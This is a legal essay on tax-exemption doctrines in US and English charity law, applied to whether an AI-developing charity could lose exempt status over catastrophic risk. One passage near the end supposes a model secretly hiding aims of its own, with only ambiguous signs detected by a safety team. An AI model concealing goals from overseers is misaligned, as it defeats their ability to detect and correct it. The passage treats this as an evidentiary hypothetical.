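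Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter, agreed that the nation had a strong policy against racial discrimination and that Congress could deny exemption to schools that practised it, but he thought Congress had not done so. In his view the conditions written into the statute were the only ones, and Congress had revised them for almost a century. It added the prevention of cruelty in 1918, literary purposes in 1921, a limit on lobbying in 1934, and testing for public safety in 1954. Rehnquist asked why Congress would have made these changes if the word "charitable" already contained the whole standard.

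Rehnquist also answered Burger's other points. Burger had warned that, without a public policy rule, a school for pickpockets or terrorists would be exempt as educational, but Rehnquist thought neither would meet the IRS's own definition of education. He cited the law on social clubs as evidence that Congress knew how to prohibit discrimination when it wanted to. He noted that the IRS had taken the schools' view for decades, then changed its position in the middle of a lawsuit it was losing.

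Rehnquist probably had the better argument on the statute's text alone, and Powell came close to admitting it. But under Rehnquist's reading, nothing in the statute deals with a genuinely educational body that does serious harm by lawful means, and he was content to leave that problem to Congress.

### Whether the test weighs anything

Some of Burger's language suggests weighing benefit against harm. He referred to a purpose that undermines any public benefit, and said in a footnote that the pervasive influence of discrimination outweighs any benefit the schools might otherwise provide. He also quoted the treatise from which Leventhal had taken the idea that a charity's advantages must more than offset the burden of its privileges.

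The justices did not, however, weigh the schools' benefits against their harms. They had no evidence about how many students the schools educated well, or how much harm the dating rules did. They didn't ask whether a better university with the same rules would have been entitled to its exemption. Once Burger had established that there was a public policy and that the schools had breached it, he concluded that they could not be "viewed as conferring a public benefit". The only real balancing in the opinion is between the government's interest and the burden on religion, which is a matter of constitutional law.

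Another of Burger's footnotes supports the same conclusion. In it he left open how the doctrine applies to bodies that do benefit the public, a question that a court comparing benefit with harm would have to answer. Burger avoided it by treating the schools as providing no public benefit at all, although Powell's remark about their secular teaching shows how artificial this was.

The doctrine therefore works as a threshold. A court asks whether a fundamental policy exists and whether the body's activity is contrary to it. If both are true, the body loses its exemption however much good it does. If there is real doubt about the policy, even proof of great harm will not remove the exemption. The American doctrine thus requires certainty about the government's position, whereas the English "clear case" standard requires an objector to have clear evidence of the harm itself.

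The American doctrine helps an objector in that nobody needs to put a value on the harm, so Lord Porter's question about what weight should tip the scale doesn't arise. Its large disadvantage is that Congress, the courts and the executive must already have condemned the conduct, and they usually respond slowly to a new danger. A warning from scientists could not establish a public policy on AI risk without them, and whether they have adopted one is a separate question.

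### The doctrine since 1983

The Congressional Research Service found that, outside racial discrimination in education, courts have only occasionally mentioned the doctrine as a possible ground for denying exemption. The IRS has said in the past that federal policies against other kinds of discrimination were "not so clearly and uniformly established". One study of the IRS's written decisions since 2004 found none that denied exemption because of discrimination based on sex, age, disability or sexual orientation.

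Within its own field, the doctrine has reached beyond schools that acknowledge discriminating. In the Tax Court case *Virginia Education Fund v. Commissioner* (1985), a fund that gave money to private schools but ran none lost its exemption because it could not show that the schools it supported had adopted and followed nondiscriminatory admissions policies. A funder can evidently lose its exempt status because of what its grantees do.

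In *Calhoun Academy v. Commissioner* (1990), the Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a private school because the school had not proved that it applied its nondiscriminatory policy in good faith. The school had announced the policy in a local newspaper, but the IRS still inferred that it discriminated. It had opened while nearby public schools were desegregating, and it adopted the policy only shortly before it applied for exemption. About half the local population was Black, but no Black pupil had ever enrolled or applied. The court did not require the school to actively recruit Black pupils.

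The IRS has continued to use this kind of inference. *Determination Letter 1036024* (2010) revoked the exemption of a school that had opened around the time of court-ordered desegregation. It cited the school's minimal Black enrolment, its lack of Black teachers and administrators, and statements blaming Black families for not enrolling their children. In a similar revocation, *Determination Letter 1033039* (2010), the IRS also relied on the school's failure to show comprehensive efforts to reach the Black community. Relying on that failure comes close to demanding the positive steps that the Tax Court had not required in *Calhoun*.

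In these cases the "no doubt" requirement applies to the policy, not to the facts. Once a policy is established as fundamental, the organization has to prove that it complies, and circumstantial evidence against it may be enough. Outside race cases, the IRS seldom reaches the question of compliance because it can't show that such a policy exists.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to extend the doctrine, more sharply since the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in 2015. Brunson and Herzig, in *A Diachronic Approach to Bob Jones* (2017), worried that religious bodies could not know in advance which conduct would become contrary to fundamental policy. They suggested tying the doctrine to an existing body of law, such as constitutional equal protection law, and having the Treasury list the forms of discrimination it would not accept. Mayer and Pohlman, in *What Is Caesar's, What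 Is God's* (2021), addressed the question about churches that Burger had set aside, and argued for limits on applying the doctrine to them.

A published list would give charities fair warning, which Burger's test does not, but it would also give the Treasury much of the power that Powell wanted to keep from the IRS. A list of forms of discrimination would not cover other harms, such as pollution or dangerous research, though Burger did not confine his reasoning to discrimination.

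### The threat to Harvard's exemption

In April 2025 Harvard University rejected federal demands about its admissions, hiring and campus discipline. President Trump then suggested that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, and wrote that exemption depends entirely on acting in the public interest. In May he announced that the government would take the exemption away. Harvard replied that this had no legal basis. A federal statute also forbids the president to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer.

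Trump's wording is close to Burger's phrase about harmony with the public interest, and the episode resembles what Powell feared. But Burger also set a "no doubt" standard, and a university's quarrel with one administration does not show that it has violated a policy on which all three branches agree.

Race in admissions would be a more serious ground. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard's admissions system violated the Civil Rights Act. But the Court had allowed universities to treat race as one factor among several for the previous 45 years, so it would be difficult to argue that Harvard's earlier admissions were beyond doubt contrary to fundamental policy. The Treasury itself says that universities have changed their admissions policies since the decision. Harvard would also have a strong objection if the government singled it out for a practice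 that many other universities shared.

### The proposed regulation on private schools

The Treasury and the IRS have since proposed a general rule, published on September 4, 2026. Under the IRS's *Racial Nondiscrimination in Private Schools* (2026), a private school or university would lose its exemption if it discriminated by race, colour, or national or ethnic origin in any admissions policy, scholarship, athletic programme or other programme it runs or supports. The rule would cover discrimination "for any purpose", including efforts to increase diversity or make up for past injustice. Schools could still select pupils by religion.

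Under a procedure it issued in 1975, the IRS lets schools favour racial minorities in admissions and financial aid if the purpose and effect are to promote a nondiscriminatory policy. The proposal would remove that permission. The IRS estimates that the change may affect 18,000 private schools, colleges and universities and 750,000 students who may qualify for scholarships based on race or ethnicity. It expects nearly all schools to comply and keep their exemption, for example by using family income or geography as criteria.

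The agency says the rule rests on the same fundamental policy that Burger identified. It cites the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, the Civil Rights Act, and a line of cases from *Brown* through *Bob Jones* to *Students for Fair Admissions*. It also cites Eisenhower's 1957 executive order on school desegregation and two executive orders from 2025. It says the rule applies regardless of the intent behind the discrimination "or the legality of such discrimination".

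Burger's opinion gives this some support. He wrote that racial discrimination in education is contrary to public policy, whatever the school's reasons and however sincere they are. In 1976 the Supreme Court also held that the statute applied in *Runyon* protects people of every race equally. If the policy is against racial classification as such, a scholarship reserved for Black students breaches it just as a whites-only admissions rule does.

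But Burger was describing a policy that officials had confirmed for a quarter of a century, and the policy in the proposal is much newer in its present form. From 1978 to 2023 the Supreme Court permitted some race-conscious admissions, and in 2016 it upheld the system at the University of Texas. The 2023 case concerned admissions at a state university and another that received federal money, not scholarships at a private primary school. Both recent executive orders come from the administration that is proposing the rule. An opponent of the rule could reasonably say that doubt remains, at least about measures meant to help groups that schools once excluded.

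The argument from Congress's silence is also awkward for the IRS. Burger thought it significant that Congress had known of the 1971 ruling for twelve years and left it alone, but Congress has now left the 1975 permission alone for about fifty years. The agency cannot count on much deference either, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

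The proposal's wording confirms that nobody would weigh benefit against harm. The IRS would treat a school with a forbidden policy as failing the operational test. That test normally allows an organization an insubstantial amount of activity outside its exempt purposes, but the proposal has no such allowance. A university with thousands of students and a major research hospital could therefore lose its exemption over a single scholarship fund.

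The 60-day comment period ended in early November 2026. The IRS expects to issue a final regulation before May 31, 2027, and the rule would apply to tax years that begin after that date. Until the regulation is final, the 1971 ruling and the 1975 procedure remain in force.

### Who declares a policy fundamental

In theory, no single institution can make a policy fundamental. Burger relied on agreement among all three branches and said it would be strange for the IRS to ignore what they had declared.

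Private litigants, the courts and the executive have each pushed for changes at different times. Black families in Mississippi sued when the IRS was unwilling to act, and a court pushed the agency into changing its position. When the Reagan administration tried to change it back, judges stopped it, so an administration could not repeal a fundamental policy just because it no longer believed in it. In 2026 the executive is trying to extend a policy further than before, and the courts will probably have to decide how far the branches agree on it.

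A court can rule on an exemption only if someone is able to sue. A body that loses its exemption can always do so, as both schools did. Outsiders who think the IRS is too lenient are in a much weaker position than they were in 1969. Princeton University notes that in *Allen v. Wright* (1984), Black parents complained that the IRS was still exempting schools that discriminated. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the parents could not sue, because the stigma they said their children suffered was too abstract an injury. People who feared that an exempt body's work would cause a catastrophe would face a similar difficulty, since they would have to show an injury of their own before a court would consider whether any fundamental policy was at stake.

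## Illegal activity as a separate ground

An American charity that breaks the law can lose its tax exemption even if Congress, the courts and the executive have never agreed on a policy about its conduct. Under the illegality doctrine, an objector must show that the charity's purpose or activities violate a particular law. This is often easier than proving "no doubt" about a fundamental national policy, as *Bob Jones University* requires, but the doctrine does not cover dangerous activities that no law forbids.

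Lawyers do not always separate the illegality and public policy doctrines. *Testing Boundaries* (Holmes and James, 2025), a presentation for nonprofit lawyers, puts violations of public policy under the heading of illegality. The overlap is understandable because both doctrines come from the rule that a charitable trust's purpose may not be illegal or contrary to public policy. The Supreme Court has endorsed the public policy doctrine but, according to the Council on Foundations' *FAQ*, has never directly considered illegality as a reason for revoking an exemption.

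### Illegal purposes and illegal activities

Under the doctrine, an organisation cannot qualify for exemption if its purpose is illegal, or if its purpose is lawful but it engages in substantial illegal activity.

The rule against illegal purposes comes from trust law. Under the standard treatise on trusts that the IRS relies on, a purpose is illegal if the trust property is to be used for a crime or if the trust tends to encourage crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Illegality Doctrine and 501(c)(3) Organizations* (2024) gives the usual justification that an organisation with an illegal purpose serves no public purpose and adds to the government's costs. Exempting it from tax would subsidise activity that the government is trying to prevent.

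For illegal activities, the IRS relies mainly on the statutory words "operated exclusively" and the operational test based on them. These do not quite settle the matter, because a crime can further a good cause. For example, a group that breaks into a laboratory and rescues animals may well prevent cruelty. The IRS therefore also relies on trust law, under which planned activities that violate the law do not count as furthering a charitable purpose, whatever good they do.

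Other kinds of exempt organisation get more lenient treatment. In 1969 the IRS ruled that a social club could keep its exemption despite running gambling machines that were illegal under local law, because the gambling was recreation for members and their guests. A trade association that fixes prices will generally keep its exemption unless a court has found a violation and the price-fixing is one of its principal activities. Neither has to be charitable, so the trust-law rule does not apply to either.

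### The peace group

The standard example of an illegal purpose is a pacifist organisation that applied for exemption in the 1970s. It wanted to educate the public about non-violence, and its main activity was sponsoring protests at military bases, federal agencies and defence companies. To maximise publicity, it urged demonstrators to block traffic, disrupt government work and stop the movement of supplies. These acts violated local ordinances and breached public order.

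The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975) refused the exemption. The agency reasoned that the organisation encouraged crimes by planning and sponsoring these events, which showed an illegal purpose and increased the burdens of government. It did not dispute that peace is a worthy aim. It also refused exemption under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare organisations.

The offences were fairly minor, and the IRS did not claim that anyone had been hurt. They mattered because the organisation intended them. The IRS said this intention meant it was not unfairly penalising "an isolated or inadvertent violation of a regulatory statute".

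Five years later the agency's lawyers considered another organisation that used confrontation to get publicity. Its members nonviolently confronted foreign hunters of endangered marine mammals, did research and sent speakers to schools. The organisation received its exemption because there was no evidence that it had used or advocated illegal methods, and two acts of Congress showed that national policy favoured protecting the animals. Confrontation was acceptable as long as it was lawful, did not conflict with clear public policy and was reasonably related to a charitable purpose.

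### How much illegal activity is substantial

*Activities That Are Illegal or Contrary to Public Policy* (1985), a training text for IRS staff, says that they must consider both the seriousness and the amount of an organisation's illegal activity. Its main example comes from a memorandum that the agency's lawyers wrote in 1971. An organisation might have to commit many breaches of local pollution rules, amounting to a sizable percentage of its operations, before it lost its exemption. But it would not be exempt if it devoted even a small fraction of its activities (0.01 per cent in the original memorandum) to robbing banks.

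The lawyers added that even a small amount of planned violence or terrorism would also be substantial. They did not say where offences between pollution and bank robbery would fall. The Congressional Research Service considers the doctrine's reach uncertain because there are few decisions. Even a charity that takes careful legal advice may not know how much risk it is taking.

The illegality test compares the illegal part of an organisation's work with the rest and adjusts for the gravity of the offence. Unlike the English test, it does not weigh benefit against harm, so a hospital that robbed banks could not keep its exemption by showing that its medical work did more good than the robberies did harm.

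### Whose acts count

Under the 1985 text, an act counts as the organisation's only if an official committed it under actual or purported authority, an agent committed it within the agent's authority, or the organisation ratified it. A volunteer who vandalises a building on the way home from a charity's protest therefore does not put the charity's exemption at risk, unless its board planned the vandalism or approved it afterwards.

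Donors' crimes do not count against a charity either, unless accepting or using the money is itself illegal.

The IRS's *Determination Letter 201924018* (2019) revoked an organisation's exemption partly because of its executive director's illegal conduct. The organisation had also made material misstatements in its application and had lobbied Congress and the executive branch. The revocation went back to the organisation's beginnings because the misstatements and the illegal conduct did. Since the IRS relied on several grounds, the letter is weak evidence that a director's illegal conduct alone would be enough for revocation.

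If a charity controls a company that is a separate legal person, and the company breaks the law, the attribution rule would require an objector to show that the charity's officials directed the violation, that the company acted as the charity's agent, or that the charity ratified the violation. Owning the company's shares would not obviously be enough.

### Whether the IRS needs a conviction

In the peace group's case, the IRS's lawyers said that planning and sponsoring illegal acts was in itself inconsistent with charity, so they did not need to decide whether anyone had committed a crime at the demonstrations. The agency could therefore act without waiting for convictions, but it still had to show that the organisation itself had done the planning.

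The same training text describes a much more cautious approach to trade associations. The IRS took the position that it could not properly decide whether someone had violated a law outside the tax code, because it lacked the procedures that protect the accused in court. That reasoning seems to apply equally to charities, although the text does not extend it to them.

In practice, according to the Council on Foundations, the IRS will generally rely on a court's finding when the law in question is not a tax law, unless the illegal activity is "so blatant" that the agency has to act first. Openly sponsoring a blockade might meet that test, but a disputed violation of a legal standard for AI testing almost certainly would not. An objector would therefore probably have to win a case under that law before the developer's exemption was at risk.

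### The main court decisions

*Church of Scientology of California v. Commissioner* (1984) is the leading case. The Tax Court found that the church had conspired for eight years to stop the IRS from investigating it and collecting taxes. Its members falsified records, burgled IRS offices and stole government documents. Criminal courts convicted some of its officials of burglary and of conspiring to obstruct justice.

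The church argued that prosecuting individuals would be less intrusive than taxing the whole organisation and would better respect its members' religious freedom. The Tax Court replied that the government had a separate interest in not subsidising crime. Upholding the exemption, it said, would let the church conspire against the IRS at taxpayers' expense. The church also had fair warning, because conspiring to defraud the United States had been a crime for more than a century. The ruling covered only the tax years 1970 to 1972, and the church was free to show that it qualified in later years.

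As Holmes and James explain, the court did not have to ask whether the illegal activity was substantial, because it found that criminal tax fraud was one of the church's main purposes. It inferred this purpose from years of systematic conduct, not from the church's founding documents. The case is less useful for showing how the doctrine works on its own, because the court also denied the exemption on other grounds.

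*Mysteryboy, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2010) concerned an applicant's proposed activities. The organisation wanted to legalise sex between adults and children and change the child pornography laws, and it planned to observe sexual behaviour between adults and minors. The Tax Court held that these plans would promote activities that federal and state law prohibited. A court can therefore apply this ground before any offence is committed, but only if the planned activity would break a law or encourage others to break one.

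In *Iowaska Church of Healing v. Werfel* (2024), the church's members held religious ceremonies at which they drank ayahuasca, a tea containing a drug that the Controlled Substances Act restricts. The church had no religious exemption from that act, so the federal appeal court in Washington held that the church's main purpose was "illegal on its face". The members' beliefs were sincere, and the result did not require a conviction or proof that the tea had harmed anyone. An organisation that challenges a denial of tax exemption generally bears the burden of proof, and the church had not shown that its ceremonies were legal.

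### Four hard cases

None of these decisions concerned a single serious offence. The bank-robbery example suggests that a charity could lose its exemption if its board approved one burglary to steal a rival's research, but it is odd to call one burglary a substantial "part" of an organisation's activities. The IRS could argue more convincingly that a board that plans a serious crime has adopted an illegal purpose, at least for that year. If an employee committed the burglary without authority and the board reported it to the police, the charity should keep its exemption.

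A regulatory breach that leads to a small fine is at the other extreme. One late safety report looks like the isolated or inadvertent violation that the IRS had in mind in 1975, and it would probably take many of them to matter. A small fine for something dangerous is harder to assess. A frontier AI statute might, for example, impose a modest penalty for failing to report that a model can help people make weapons, even though the consequences could be very serious. The IRS's examples do not settle whether to judge seriousness by the penalty or by the possible consequences, because bank robbery is serious on both measures. The penalty is the more predictable guide, since the legislature chose it, but a board that deliberately hid the danger would be in a much worse position than one that misread a deadline.

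Negligence fits the doctrine badly. A charity that carelessly injures someone may have to pay damages, but carelessness is usually not a crime, and nobody adopts it as a purpose. The IRS also stressed intention in the peace group's case, which weighs against revoking an exemption over an accident. This is a large gap, because an AI catastrophe could easily come from a release that the developer honestly but carelessly thought was safe. If managers kept releasing models after a court had found their precautions inadequate, their conduct would begin to look deliberate. An objector would still need to show that the conduct was illegal in the relevant sense, and not just grounds for compensation.

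Public nuisance is, roughly, the civil wrong of unreasonably interfering with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. The IRS's materials are mostly about crimes, but they do not clearly exclude civil law. The 1985 text refers to "constitutionally valid laws" in general, and the Tax Court in the Scientology case considered standards found in both criminal and civil statutes. But nobody can be sure an interference is unreasonable until a judge has looked at the facts. If an agency called something a nuisance before a court did, it would be making much the same judgment about harm that the illegality doctrine is supposed to avoid.

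### The loan-forgiveness order

In March 2025 President Trump used the language of the doctrine in an order on student loan forgiveness. Under the Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme, the government cancels the rest of a borrower's federal student loan after 120 monthly payments made while working in a public service job. Any full-time job at a section 501(c)(3) organisation counts. The order, *Restoring Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2025), directed the Education Department to exclude employers whose activities have a "substantial illegal purpose".

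The order's examples included helping people to violate immigration law, supporting terrorism, and a pattern of violating state tort laws. It listed public nuisance under the last of these, alongside trespassing, vandalism, disorderly conduct and obstructing highways. The phrase "substantial illegal purpose" comes from the Scientology case, which involved burglary and fraud against the government. Blocking a road, however, is closer to what the peace group did, and a nuisance need not involve criminal intent.

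The Education Department issued its final rule on October 31, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2026) explains that the department narrowed the part about nuisance and similar wrongs. Under that part, a state court would need to have established an employer's pattern of violations in a final judgment that was not a default judgment. For the other categories, the Secretary of Education could decide whether the evidence made illegal activity more likely than not. An excluded employer would stay excluded for ten years unless the Secretary accepted its plan to correct the problem.

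More than 20 states and several cities and nonprofit groups sued. On June 30, 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, federal judges in Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. each struck it down. *Memorandum of Decision* (Joun, 2026), the Massachusetts ruling, held that the department had no power to add an exception to Congress's definition of a public service job. That definition covers broad categories of work and expressly excludes only members of Congress.

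The department had cited the illegality doctrine as support. Joun answered that the Supreme Court upheld the IRS's approach in *Bob Jones University* partly because Congress had known about it for years without changing it, and that nothing similar had happened with student loans. Amir Ali, the judge in Washington, likewise found that loan law had no equivalent to the long connection between tax exemption and charitable trusts.

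Joun also found the rule arbitrary. The Education Department expected it to affect fewer than ten employers a year, and had not explained why it covered six categories of conduct but left out financial fraud and tax evasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Joun thought the rule threatened free speech, while a department official defended it as a "commonsense policy" to keep taxpayers from subsidising illegal activities. The administration dropped its appeals on October 21, 2026, according to *The legal fight over the public service student loan forgiveness overhaul may be over* (Newhouse, 2026).

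All of this concerned loan law, and neither judge decided what the IRS may do. Under the rule, a charity's employees could have lost a valuable benefit while the charity stayed exempt from tax. Joun said that courts should no longer infer an agency's powers from Congress's silence, and a charity might try to use that remark against the IRS. But the Supreme Court's decision in *Bob Jones University* still binds lower courts, and the rule about substantial illegal activity is based on the text of the tax code as well as history.

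### The risk of political misuse

A government that wants to punish its critics can look for laws they have broken. *Evolving Threats to the Tax-Exempt Status of 501(c)(3) Nonprofits* (2025), published by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, gives examples from both parties. After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, the senior minority-party senator on the Finance Committee asked the IRS to revoke the exemption of groups that had "played a role" in that day's illegal acts. More recently, the House Ways and Means Committee asked the IRS to investigate groups that support Palestinian rights, over alleged links to terrorism and unlawful protests.

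ICNL worries that officials could interpret helping someone to break the law too broadly. They might accuse a charity that feeds undocumented immigrants of aiding immigration offences, or one that runs diversity training of aiding discrimination. ICNL wants the IRS to find an illegal purpose only where an organisation promotes lawbreaking intentionally and in more than an isolated incident.

The illegality doctrine is in one respect harder for officials to abuse than the public policy doctrine, because they have to name a law and cannot rely on their own idea of the public interest. But they still choose whom to investigate and have considerable discretion over what counts as "substantial". Waiting for a court's finding is probably the best protection against abuse, though it also makes the doctrine slow, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a deployment planned for next month.

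The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the doctrine into the tax code and list the activities for which an organisation would lose its exemption. This would give charities clearer warning, but the loan rule showed that whoever writes such a list can choose offences associated with their opponents.

### Unlawful purposes in English law

ICNL traces the American doctrine to the English law of charitable trusts, and the rule about purposes is much the same in both countries. In England, a purpose contrary to law cannot be for the public benefit, so it is not charitable, whatever good it might do.

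English law has no equivalent of the American rule about substantial illegal activity, because charitable status depends on what a body was set up to do. If the peace group's constitution had committed it to civil disobedience, it would have been denied charitable status in England too, perhaps also for being political. If the constitution had mentioned only education about peace and the trustees had organised the blockades anyway, the group could have remained a charity while the Charity Commission acted against the trustees and the police dealt with the offences.

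The rule could apply to the imaginary charity whose founders required it "to advance AI by releasing every model at once". Suppose Parliament made it a crime to release a model that had failed a safety test. If the charity were founded after the ban, its purpose would require its trustees to commit a crime whenever a model failed. An objector would no longer need a clear case that the releases did more harm than good. If the charity already existed when the ban took effect, its trustees would have to stop the illegal releases immediately and would presumably need a cy-près scheme to change the purpose.

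## Whether a risk of catastrophe counts as harm

No reported English decision seems to have refused a body charitable status because its work carried a small chance of disaster. The 1947 decision rested on firm findings about medicine, but the harm from a dangerous AI model is in doubt. An objector would therefore have to extend that decision, and the argument would need four premises:

1. Detriment includes harm that is likely to happen in the future.
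2. A small chance of an enormous harm already has some weight today.
3. That weight can exceed the benefit.
4. If it does, the purpose, or this way of pursuing it, is not beneficial.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Lord Wright is the best authority for the first premise. In a passage that the Upper Tribunal quoted in 2011, he said that consequences must be "foreseen or imagined". The tax commissioners had done this when they predicted what medicine would lose without animal experiments.

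The word "imagined" is narrower here than it sounds. Lord Wright was describing consequences that he thought followed plainly from the commissioners' findings, and he did not suggest that a judge could imagine the findings themselves.

An AI charity could also point out that the Anti-Vivisection Society would have harmed medicine by succeeding. If a charity exists to make AI benefit humanity and its model kills a million people, it has failed at that purpose, so on this view the deaths do not result from the purpose.

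This defence would also excuse a charity for the sick whose treatment kills its patients, since that charity has failed at its purpose too. Yet OSCR, the Scottish regulator, refused an applicant partly because its cancer treatment might injure patients. The Upper Tribunal also referred to harm from implementing an object in a particular way, which covers harm done in pursuing the object as well as harm from achieving it. The first premise is therefore fairly secure, at least for harm that somebody can show is likely, though most of the difficulty concerns likelihood.

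### Proving a risk without proving the harm

Suppose testers show that a model gives untrained people accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus. They have proved a risk, but they can't prove that anyone will make the virus, because that depends on what strangers later decide to do. Under the second premise, proof of the risk is enough for it to count as harm when harm is weighed against benefit.

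English judges have dealt with this problem in accident claims and child protection cases. Their decisions are only analogies here, so a charity tribunal would not have to follow them.

Jean Davies left her husband, and five weeks later a negligent driver killed him. She claimed compensation for the loss of his financial support. Her husband had wanted her back, but she had not agreed, and shortly before his death he told his solicitor to start divorce proceedings. She had lost his support only if she would eventually have gone back to him. The trial judge asked whether a reconciliation was more likely than not, and dismissed her claim.

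In *Davies v Taylor* (1972), Lord Reid said in the House of Lords that this was the wrong test. A past event either happened or did not, and a civil court treats it as proved if the evidence shows that it probably happened. Nobody can prove that a future event will happen. "All that you can do is to evaluate the chance," he said. If the chance of a reconciliation was 40 per cent, the court should work out what the widow would have received had the couple been living together, then reduce the award to reflect the chance that she would not have returned. Lord Diplock had taken the same approach in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), saying that damages should reflect future chances "whether they are more or less than even".

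Mrs Davies still lost. Lord Reid would count a chance only if it was "substantial", and would ignore a "speculative" one. A chance of one in a thousand looks speculative by ordinary standards. Ignoring it hardly matters in a claim for lost support, because a thousandth of the award would not pay for the hearing. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths means a thousand expected deaths, and Lord Reid had no reason to consider whether a loss could be large enough to make so small a chance count.

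The analogy has other limits. Lord Nicholls restated the distinction between past facts and future prospects in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a House of Lords case about a doctor who failed to diagnose a cancer. But he was in the minority, and the patient recovered nothing for his reduced chance of survival. Charitable status is also all or nothing, so judges cannot grant 40 per cent of it as they could with a sum of money.

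Child protection law is a closer analogy because its courts must decide whether to act on a danger at all. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may place a child in care only if it is satisfied that the child is suffering significant harm or is "likely" to suffer it. *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), a House of Lords case, began when a teenage girl accused her mother's partner of sexually abusing her for years. A jury acquitted him, but the local council still asked for care orders for her three younger sisters on the ground that he was a danger to them too.

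Lord Nicholls, giving the main speech for the majority, held that "likely" meant a real possibility, one that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The harm did not have to be more likely than not. A walker who asks whether it is likely to rain on Kinder Scout, a hill in Derbyshire, wants to know if there is a real risk of rain. Similarly, a child may need protection even when the chance of harm is below 50%.

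Unlike *Davies*, this gives an objector a reason to take a smaller chance seriously when the harm would be worse. Lord Nicholls didn't say how small the chance can be. He was discussing risks somewhat below 50 per cent, and nothing in his speech suggests that he had one in a thousand in mind.

The council lost by three votes to two because it had not proved the facts on which the alleged risk depended. The majority held that a court must base its view of the future on facts, and that the council must prove any disputed facts on the balance of probabilities. The younger girls were in danger only if the man had abused their sister. The trial judge was "more than a little suspicious" that he had, but did not find it proved. Lord Nicholls said that if suspicion were enough, accused people would in effect have to disprove the allegations against them. The House of Lords followed this ruling in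 2008, according to a case summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB.

Lord Lloyd dissented. He thought that evidence could still count even if it was too weak to prove a past event, and that the judge should have asked whether all the evidence together showed a real possibility of future harm. Social workers might have several credible but unproved worries about a family, and he did not think Parliament meant to leave a court powerless in that situation.

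Their disagreement matters for AI because some dangers depend on facts about a model that testers can establish, while others depend on facts they can only suspect. Testers can establish whether a model gives usable instructions for making a virus, and a tribunal could use that fact to estimate the chance of misuse. But suppose the safety team fears that the model is hiding aims of its own, and has only ambiguous signs of this. If the whole danger depends on that fear being correct, the majority's approach would exclude the danger, while Lord Lloyd would let the tribunal consider the signs together. Even Lord Nicholls accepted that minor facts can add up to a real possibility, so a record of odd behaviour, weak security and ignored warnings might be enough without proof of the hidden aims.

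Lord Nicholls also said that serious allegations are usually less likely to be true, so it takes stronger evidence to prove them. The council's barrister had complained that this makes the worst dangers the hardest to prove. When the feared harm is more serious, a court requires a lower probability that it will happen, but may want stronger evidence of the facts on which that probability depends.

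An AI charity would have less claim to this protection than a parent. A care order can take a child from its family, whereas a charity is asking for a privilege and has to establish its status. But the Upper Tribunal requires a "clear case" from anyone who says an ordinarily charitable purpose does harm. The second premise is therefore plausible, but a court would have to take a new step to accept it.

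### One chance in a thousand of a million deaths

The third premise is easier to test with invented numbers. A charity has an AI system that will certainly save 500 lives by improving diagnosis in hospitals. The system also has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Everyone accepts these figures.

An economist would probably compare expected values, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths (0.001 × 1,000,000) and the benefit is 500 lives saved, so by this measure the system does more harm than good.

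Under a "more likely than not" test, the charity wins. The court gives the disaster no weight because it will almost certainly not happen, which leaves only the 500 lives on the other side. Lord Simon described the civil standard in *Davies v Taylor* as odds of at least 51 to 49 that something has happened "or will do so", as quoted in a speech published by the UK Supreme Court. The chance of disaster would have to be about 500 times greater to meet that standard. The court would then presumably count all million deaths, though it would have counted none at 49 per cent. Lord Reid objected to this kind of jump because he saw little difference between 49 and 51.

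The result under the "clear case" standard depends on what the objector must clearly show. If the objector must show that the disaster will happen, the charity wins again. If the objector need only show that the risk exists and outweighs the benefit, the objector has proved the risk but may still lose, because a ratio of two to one is much closer than the balance in 1947.

Changing the probability tenfold in each direction gives these results:

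| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths, against 500 lives saved | Expected value | More likely than not | Clear case, if a proved risk counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Harmful | Beneficial | Doubtful, probably beneficial |
| 1% | 10,000 | Harmful | Beneficial | Harmful |

The expected-value answer changes when the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Few people could say with confidence whether the risk from a new technology is above or below that level. At 1 per cent the expected harm is twenty times the benefit, and a court that accepted the figure would find it hard to call the case unclear. The "more likely than not" test gives the same answer in every row, which makes it predictable, but it gives no weight to an expected 100,000 deaths when the chance is one in ten.

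Another oddity of that test is that the same purpose would pass or fail depending on how far ahead the judge chose to look. A charity can last for ever, so a court might have to consider the risk over many years. If a purpose carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, the chance is a little under 10 per cent over ten years and about 63 per cent over a hundred.

So the third premise is arithmetically correct, but it has legal force only if a court discounts harms by their probability instead of ignoring unlikely ones. *Davies v Taylor* supports discounting, though for a different purpose, and no English charity case expressly supports it.

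### From the risk to the purpose

The fourth premise often fails even if the other three are true. Suppose the charity in the example could spend six months on further tests, which would cut the chance of disaster to 0.01 per cent but delay the system, so that it saved 250 people instead of 500. Expected deaths from a disaster would fall from 1,000 to 100, fewer than the 250 people saved. On these figures the charity's purpose is beneficial, and only immediate release is harmful.

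In that situation an English objector is challenging the trustees' decision, unless the constitution requires immediate release or the charity has no other realistic way to work. The premise is fully true only if every practical way of pursuing the purpose creates a risk that outweighs its benefit. Some critics believe this about building systems much more intelligent than people, but to prove it they would have to rule out safer methods that nobody has invented yet.

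### Objections to counting the risk

Nobody has observed enough similar AI systems to measure how often they cause disasters, so any probability is partly a judgment. If three equally credible experts put the chance at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, their average is 0.37 per cent, which gives 3,700 expected deaths. Most of that figure comes from the highest estimate, so the most pessimistic expert would largely decide the case. A court could instead prefer one expert, as courts often do, but its choice of expert would then decide the result.

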